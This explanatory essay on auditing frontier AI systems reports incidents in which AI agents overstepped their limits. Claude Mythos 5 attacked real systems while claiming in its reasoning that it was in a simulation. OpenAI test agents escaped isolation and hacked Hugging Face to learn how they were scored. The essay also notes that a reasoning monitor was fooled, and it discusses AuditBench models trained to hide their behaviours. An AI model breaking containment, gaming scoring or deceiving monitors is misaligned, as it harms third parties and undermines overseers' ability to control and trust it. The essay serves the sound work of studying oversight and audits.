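In July Anthropic explained that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September its explanation was less charitable, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran the model from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

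Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack, but Anthropic had turned some of them off for the test, as is standard in such exercises.

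Anthropic's audits before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure what they would do in a real system, and it cannot reasonably test this by letting them attack one.

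Anthropic also had trouble finding all the incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that belonged in the search. It noticed the omission in August while collecting material for an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and then found the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a March review, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misbehaviour was very low. METR acknowledged it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The January break-in happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict that record, but nobody knew about it when METR did its review. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low rather than very low.

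### Six days at OpenAI

A dishonest company could give its auditor falsified answers, which are very hard to detect from the answers alone. Even a cooperative company decides much of what an auditor can learn, as an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed.

That July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and data, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

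METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, covering topics such as the order of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents had concealed their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it or whether the company's planned remedies were adequate.

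The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of reruns that Anthropic used to test Mythos 5's account of itself.

OpenAI also chose the first set of evidence, about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR checked these by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to trace each to an agent in the set. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use this kind of check when a company selects the evidence.

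The material was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. These copies made mistakes and tended to favor the attackers' account of events. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident it would have detected them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

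More worryingly, METR wrote in a footnote to its report that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI did not have to invite anyone. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the breach did not even trigger California's incident-reporting rules, which are mostly limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

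### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, compares these evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, although those inspectors work for the government.

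Supporters argue that auditors working from outside a company see too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all staff use of a model. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument, since it is now an embedded evaluator at OpenAI and offers a monitoring product, but the Hugging Face example still supports its case.

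*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. It adds that a company can protect its secrets better when outsiders work on the company's own systems.

Critics fear that the evaluators will come to identify with the company. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor and director of Pangloss Consulting, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also believes that auditors need access to people above all, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Auditors who get to know the staff well enough to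 understand the company will probably run some risk of becoming too friendly with them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) proposed some protections. The forum is a group of research organisations, including some that do this work. It wants companies to host several evaluators with different views, let them speak directly to the board, and protect them from retaliation for unflattering findings. It also sees embedded evaluators as a complement to independent outside research. This seems right, because the two kinds of auditor are good at different things. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, internal access added little to fairness audits, so an outside auditor with enough data could do those well without working alongside the company's staff.

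On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (which studies models' internals). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for its task. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo confirms it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has declined to attest.

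Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. METR, by contrast, will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies largely disregard the findings when making decisions. OpenAI's own testers had excellent access to GPT-4o, for example, but the company released the sycophantic version despite their doubts.

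### Findings without the evidence

Deep access can produce conclusions that nobody else can check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic that involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

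METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing material but accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

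Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has already failed on safety. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

So far METR has been able to publish findings that Anthropic might not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain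 and called it plausible that the speed had more than doubled. An auditor with only the public version could not have known about this uncertainty.

An earlier review by METR had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its terms let Anthropic veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own report, so Anthropic had less to protect.

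The forum's letter would limit redactions to a few purposes, such as security and intellectual property, and make them temporary. Anthropic's stated reason would probably still qualify. A company could also show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government agency, which could confirm the first evaluator's reading without making the material public.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. In its letter, the forum therefore rules out any payment that depends on the findings and asks for funding that would continue even if the report were unflattering. METR goes further and takes no payment from companies for these assessments, though it accepts free use of their models, including about $400,000 worth in six days at OpenAI.

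Refusing fees doesn't make an evaluator independent of the industry. Bak-Coleman objects that many of the forum's members rely on charitable money linked to AI companies, and that people move between the evaluators and the companies. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independence, overlooks recent employment at the audited company, past consulting and pending job offers.

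Evaluators could disclose these ties and wait a fixed period before evaluating a former employer. But stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, and many people with that experience got it at an AI company.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure an auditor. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face investigation suggests that this pressure exists even without payment or threats. It is even easier for a company to replace a critical auditor, as X did after its first audit under the Digital Services Act.

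A public body could relieve both kinds of pressure by collecting a fee from every developer, choosing the auditors and paying them itself. The law would also have to guarantee access, or companies could still give more of it to the auditors they liked. Financial auditing has adopted only part of this design. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, funded mainly by fees on those companies, but each company still hires its own auditor. Its inspections can catch careless work, and they give auditors a reason to resist a client who wants a gentler report.

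### Unearned credibility

A favourable audit can make a product look safer than the auditor has shown it to be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a good report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The White House accord does little to prevent this, since it doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed schemes could protect AI companies more than people.

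Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and state clearly what they left out. She also wants independent reviews of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if customers came to expect accreditation. The proposals are still reasonable, and disclosure takes little effort. METR's account of its work at OpenAI lists the questions it did not examine, the model it could not query and the errors its AI assistants made. That list would keep a reader from taking the investigation as proof that nothing was wrong, as a customer might after hearing only that independent experts had investigated.

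## Does repeating an audit catch what the last one missed?

A missed fault does less harm if the next audit finds it soon, which depends on how often audits take place and how good each one is. An auditor who overlooked a document may notice it next year. But some faults will survive any number of audits, because a test that never covers a subject will miss every fault in it for as long as auditors keep using that test.

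### How long a fault goes unnoticed

A simple model illustrates the delay, though no real scheme is this tidy. Suppose audits take place every T months and a fault appears at a random moment between two of them. Each audit finds the fault with probability p, whatever happened in earlier audits. The next audit is T ÷ 2 months away on average. Auditors need 1 ÷ p attempts on average, and each attempt after the first adds another T months. The expected delay is therefore:

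T ÷ 2 + T × (1 ÷ p − 1) = T × (1 ÷ p − 1/2)

| Audits | Chance that each audit finds the fault | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.5 | 18 months |
| Yearly | 0.9 | 7.3 months |
| Monthly | 0.5 | 1.5 months |

Monthly audits that find only half of all faults leave them undetected for far less time than yearly audits that find 90 percent. Even a perfect yearly audit would leave faults undetected for six months on average. Real delays are longer, because auditors take time to finish and companies take time to fix the faults. As Stan noted, the White House accord sets no date for auditors to finish.

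The model also assumes that a fault stays in place until someone finds it. If the fault lasts d months, and d is shorter than T, the chance of catching it is p × d ÷ T. OpenAI started to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o about four days after releasing it. A yearly audit on a random date would have had about a 1 percent chance of falling within those four days, and a monthly audit about 13 percent. Auditing each version before its release would avoid this timing problem.

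### Random and systematic misses

So far every miss has been random, which makes repetition very effective. The chance that a fault survives k audits is (1 − p)ᵏ, or about 3 percent after five audits if p is 0.5. Now suppose that a share b of all faults lies in a systematic blind spot, and that each audit finds each of the other faults with probability p. The share of faults that nobody has found after k audits is:

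b + (1 − b) × (1 − p)ᵏ

More audits shrink the second term towards zero but leave b unchanged. With p at 0.5, a blind spot covering 30 percent of faults has this effect:

| Number of audits | Undetected with no blind spot | Undetected with a 30 percent blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

The main limit on recurring audits is that no schedule would bring the undetected share below 30 percent. Moving from yearly to monthly audits would only bring it close to that level sooner. Running more tests within each audit has the same limit if the tests are all of the same kind.

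A clean fifth audit could mean that the product is sound or that its only remaining faults are ones the audit can't detect. Auditors can't tell which from their own results, because new findings dwindle to nothing in both cases.

An audit can miss the same things every time simply because it uses a poorly chosen measurement. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a company that repeatedly checked thousands of public web addresses for changes. The content of a page had changed between visits in 298 cases, but its length had stayed the same in 294 of them. A monitor that compared only lengths would have missed those 294 changes, and visiting the pages more often would not have helped.

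### Products that change between audits

Auditors would have to repeat their work even if they never missed anything, because the product changes. A company may retrain the model, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds another source of change, the documents that many products look up before answering. Updating them can alter the answers without any visible change to the product's code. People also find uses that nobody tested. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*.

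Many of these changes happen while the model's name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which other software uses a hosted model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers compared the averages of successive 24-hour periods and flagged only large shifts.

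The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an average endpoint would change almost once between yearly audits. The rate varied a lot between providers, and the researchers detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

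Not every change matters to an auditor. One of the 37 seems to have been a superficial change in how the software splits up text, and others may have involved only hardware. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Some unannounced changes have mattered. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts for users on X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An audit of Grok's weights would not have protected against any of them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions another episode, in which routing errors affected up to 16 percent of requests to a hosted model.

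Announced releases alone come too often for yearly audits to keep up. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. METR reviewed the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and by September Anthropic had disclosed a serious incident involving Mythos 5. An auditor who examined either company's models once a year would have seen some of these versions only after others had replaced them, if at all.

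### Keeping a conclusion current

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would assess a company's governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the product's behaviour and settings, and alert the auditors when those drift from what the audit covered.

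Each certificate would also state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had reviewed the change. Under a similar rule in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

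It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold for this, and that AI developers update their products far more often than other regulated industries do. If every small update cancelled a certificate, no certificate would last long enough to be useful. But small updates can do harm, as the ones that made GPT-4o sycophantic did.

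Detecting that something has changed is the easier part and can be very cheap. Checking one endpoint every hour with Chauvin and colleagues' method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. In experiments on small models, the method usually detected even a single step of additional training. It can't show what changed or whether the change matters, so it is best used as an alarm that prompts a fuller audit. It works only where the provider reveals the model's probabilities, which 23 percent of the working endpoints on one large marketplace did. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring query and keep the answer to it constant.

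*RADE* (2026) suggests a measure that is closer to what an auditor cares about. The auditor sends the same requests to the old and new versions of a product and records the type of outcome for each, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The drift between versions is:

D = share of requests for which the type of outcome changed

If 120 out of 10,000 requests have a different outcome, D is 1.2 percent and the auditor has 120 cases to inspect, some of which may be improvements. However, D doesn't measure changes in what an answer says. The sycophantic GPT-4o answered questions that the previous version had also answered, so D could have been close to zero while the answers got much worse. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring the answers and adding fresh requests to the fixed set.

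Continuous monitoring also needs a criterion, and people may disagree about what it should be. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The software's developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups, which is a different definition of fairness. More frequent monitoring would not have settled which definition to use. Vadlamani and colleagues think safety is even harder to define, since many researchers assume they will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

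### AI agents as auditors

Frequent audits would be expensive if people did all the work, so developers and researchers increasingly use AI agents. An agent can repeat an investigation many times from the same starting point, which a human auditor can't do after learning the answer. The agents' detection rates vary widely.

Anthropic built three such agents in 2025. One held hundreds of probing conversations at once and brought out seven of ten behaviours researchers had planted in test models, though people had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Another wrote tests for behaviours researchers described to it, and 88 percent of its attempts produced a test that distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, so running it again would probably produce more failures on the same ones.

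One agent found the hidden reward-model motive 13 percent of the time alone and 42 percent when pooled. If the attempts were independent and correct answers were always recognised, pooling just four attempts would have found it 43 percent of the time. The additional agents therefore added less than this simple model predicts. They may have settled on the same early ideas, or the pooling may have discarded some correct answers.

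The AuditBench experiments show more clearly how uneven an agent's misses can be. With chat alone, the investigator's overall success rate was 35.5 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If its chance of finding each behaviour had been 35.5 percent, 16 attempts would have found almost all of them at least once. Some behaviours appear only in particular conversations, and Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the agent cannot identify something it never observes.

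Even one success in 16 attempts is hard to use, because at ten guesses per attempt an auditor would have up to 160 guesses to check, with no indication of which was right.

False alarms also limit how much repeating an audit helps. Some companies let customers train a model further, and a customer could use this service to remove the model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested whether agents could detect such attempts. The agents caught about 50 percent of harmful training jobs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were harmful, they would catch 50 and raise 999 false alarms. Running the agents again and investigating every job flagged at least once would catch more harmful jobs if the misses were random, but it would also tend to add false alarms.

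Agents may also share a blind spot because of how developers train them. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing audit agents either refuse to play a malicious user or do it too poorly to bring out dangerous behaviour, so their estimates of catastrophic risk are too optimistic. *ANCHOR* offers its own agent as the remedy, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. Still, repeating a test reveals nothing new if the agent refuses to attempt it each time.

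People working with AI have also had mixed results. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to provoke failures with and without an AI assistant that suggested scenarios. Their average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent with the assistant, but 35 of them, almost half, provoked no failures with or without it.

### What a different auditor adds

Repeating an audit can widen its coverage if auditors change their method as they go. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes such a case.

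AI agents audited the written instructions for a chain of seven other agents, about 7,000 lines in eight files. Over nine rounds, with repairs in between, they found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 inconsistencies. The repairs probably introduced some of the errors found later. But the early rounds had examined each file separately, while later ones compared related files. Of the 51 inconsistencies, 14 involved more than one file, so rereading each file separately could not reveal them.

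The nine rounds all used models from the family that had written the instructions, so the final clean round may partly reflect a shared blind spot. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) notes that models from one family behave far more alike than models from different families, and that a pool of AI reviewers can inherit the same biases. Calboreanu therefore gave a small artificial example to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together they found all five planted errors, but five errors in 114 lines are too few to show how well such a panel would do on a real product.

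Ghanem and Al-Bander work out when a different auditor is more useful than another similar one. Their formula for the faults that similar reviewers all miss has the same form as the blind-spot formula above. Suppose a company's own tests and its outside auditor share a blind spot that covers 20 percent of faults, and each misses a tenth of the rest at random. Each alone would miss 28 percent of faults, and adding similar auditors could never reduce the share missed below 20 percent. But if the outside auditor missed 28 percent independently of the company's tests, both would miss only 0.28 × 0.28, or 7.8 percent.

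The advantage of using unrelated reviewers depends on each audit being thorough. If each reviewer instead missed half of the faults outside the blind spot, two unrelated reviewers would both miss 36 percent of all faults, while five similar ones would all miss only 22.5 percent. Repeating an audit may therefore help more at first than varying the reviewers when the audits are careless, but less when they are careful.

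Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how many independent opinions a group of n auditors provides if the correlation between any two auditors' misses is ρ:

effective number of auditors = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between auditors' errors (ρ) is 0.5, five auditors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, so using models from several companies does not guarantee independence. Even auditors who share no software may miss the same difficult cases, as separate teams of programmers do.

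Different methods can help even if they are worse on average. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds probing conversations with a model. This lowered its overall success rate to 30.9 percent, but it found different things:

| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with Petri |
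| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri |
| Opposing AI regulation (one model) | 1 of 16 | 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity |

An auditor who chose a single tool by its average score would reject Petri and lose its advantage on the second behaviour. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

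Repeat audits can use different people as well as different tools. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. Brundage and colleagues want a large pool of auditors partly to encourage different methods.

Using a variety of tools doesn't remove every blind spot. AuditBench's hardest group of models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. On these models, nine of the twelve additional tools made the investigator less successful, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

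## Why are the effects of a technology hard to foresee?

Researchers planted every fault in the AuditBench experiments, so someone had already imagined each one. Real products may have faults that nobody has imagined. An auditor may miss some possible harms because of haste or self-interest, and an outsider can often correct those omissions. Other harms would be missed however careful everyone was, for reasons that sociologists and philosophers worked out long before AI.

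### Merton's sources of surprise

The best-known account is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), which lists five reasons why actions have unexpected results. One is ignorance. The necessary knowledge may not exist, or people may have to act before they can collect it. Another is error, such as assuming that whatever worked in the past will work again. People may also want a result so much that they never consider what else will follow, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may act because their values demand it, without regard to the results. Puritans, for example, worked hard and spent little out of religious duty, and the wealth they built up as a result weakened their austerity.

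Finally, people can respond to a prediction in ways that make it false. Socialists predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, and Merton argued that their preaching helped workers to organise, which slowed the trend. A published audit could have a similar effect. If an auditor certifies a medical chatbot as reliable, patients may stop checking its advice, and each remaining error will then do more harm than the auditor estimated.

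Independence helps guard against self-interest and some kinds of error. OpenAI's managers had a product to release when they set aside their testers' doubts about GPT-4o, and an outsider would not have had that motive. But an outsider who knows as little as everyone else about a technology's effects has no advantage in predicting them.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was any theory that claims to predict the course of history from scientific laws, as Marxism does. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, examines the argument in five steps:

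1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of human history.
4. A theoretical history, comparable to theoretical physics, is therefore impossible.
5. Theories that aim to provide one are therefore misconceived.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it, so it would no longer be a future discovery. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation but could not have known how far later discoveries would raise food production. Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a formal proof. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book's preface, he developed a formal proof elsewhere, meant to show that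 neither a scientist nor a calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people have yet to learn, then nobody has it now, but that doesn't show there is anything left to learn. The essay accepts that unexpected discoveries will probably continue, because there have been many in the past. This is good evidence, but it isn't the logical proof Popper wanted. Predictions can also be partly right. Some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build it.

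The argument has a limited consequence for auditors. If knowledge keeps growing in unexpected ways, nobody can honestly certify that a list of harms is complete. But auditors could still foresee any particular harm, because somebody might make the relevant discovery before the audit. Many harms can be foreseen without a new discovery, such as criminals using a convincing voice generator for fraud. Popper allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, and many of an auditor's warnings take that form.

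### A refrigerant that passed its tests

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the classic example of a product that passed its safety tests and then did great harm. Early refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia, which could kill people if they leaked. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, wanted a replacement. Its head of research, Charles Kettering, recalled in the radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime* that the new gas must not burn, poison people or irritate them, and should not be expensive. A team under the chemist Thomas Midgley settled on the CFC dichlorodifluoromethane.

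The US Bureau of Mines then tested the new gas. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930), in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, recognised that the public had never breathed the vapour of an organic fluorine compound. They concentrated on health and explosion hazards because the gas was meant to reduce these. By a later scale of toxicity, air containing 0.5 to 1 percent sulphur dioxide could kill or seriously injure guinea pigs within five minutes, while two hours in air containing 20 percent of the new gas did not injure them. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some of the gas in front of an audience of chemists and put out a candle with his breath.

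The Bureau correctly concluded that the gas didn't burn and that in ordinary use it didn't poison anyone. A modern auditor would object to some of the procedure, because Midgley had suggested the study and advised on the experiments, and the gas's backers chose it for commercial use before the tests were finished. But a fully independent laboratory would also have passed the gas on every criterion then in use. The chemists even had the equivalent of white-box access, since they knew exactly what the gas was made of.

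In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Almost nothing near the ground breaks these gases down, so they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule, and this cycle can repeat many thousands of times. CFCs' low reactivity made them safe in a kitchen, but it also let them reach the ozone layer.

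If auditors had repeated the 1930 tests every year until Molina and Rowland's warning, the gas would have passed 44 times. Studying the atmosphere was not enough to reveal the danger either. James Lovelock, who first measured a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that its presence posed no conceivable hazard.

Popper's argument only partly fits this case. Chlorine destroys ozone whether or not anybody understands how, so only recognising the damage depended on a future discovery, and it was logically possible for a chemist to work out the reactions sooner. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 study of past hazards, classifies CFCs before 1974 as a case of "ignorance", in which nobody knew of the harm, let alone its probability. It also suggests treating a chemical's persistence as a warning sign. An auditor in 1930 who asked where the gas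 would end up might have noticed that nothing seemed likely to destroy it. This would not have revealed the threat to ozone, but it would have been a reason to keep measuring.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg traced many problems to apparently benign technologies that people come to use on a massive scale. CFCs also acquired new uses. Sayers and colleagues had tested a refrigerant, as the Bureau had asked them to, but manufacturers later put CFCs into spray cans. Unlike refrigerators, which keep the gas sealed inside, spray cans release it, and by the early 1970s they were the largest source of CFC emissions.

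### Collingridge's dilemma

The danger from CFCs continued for years after people learned of it. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but governments did not agree on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts the gases, until 1987. By then refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and electronics factories depended on CFCs.

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

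Collingridge used the car as an example. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that people in 1908 could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects on social life. The effects are now obvious, but other technologies have developed around the car, so changing it means changing many of them too. Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to correct.

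Croy objects that the dilemma ignores intermediate cases. Most technologies are neither completely unpredictable nor impossible to change, and people can often make fairly reliable forecasts about a product that resembles an older one. In 1990 nobody could foresee all the consequences of electric cars, but people could foresee far more than they could for cars in 1908. This seems right, and the difficulty of changing a technology is also a matter of degree. Change was slow for CFCs, but the treaty has since ended almost 99 percent of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances.

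Before release, a product is still easy to change, but auditors have little evidence of its effects. Later audits have more evidence, but by then customers may depend on the product. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days because few people relied on it yet. When the company replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon restored the model for subscribers.

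### Effects that no single product causes

CFCs were at least a definite product that an auditor could test. Some effects of AI arise only when several systems work together, so an audit of one system may miss them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied one such effect in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Vaid committed to the design and analysis of each experiment before running it.

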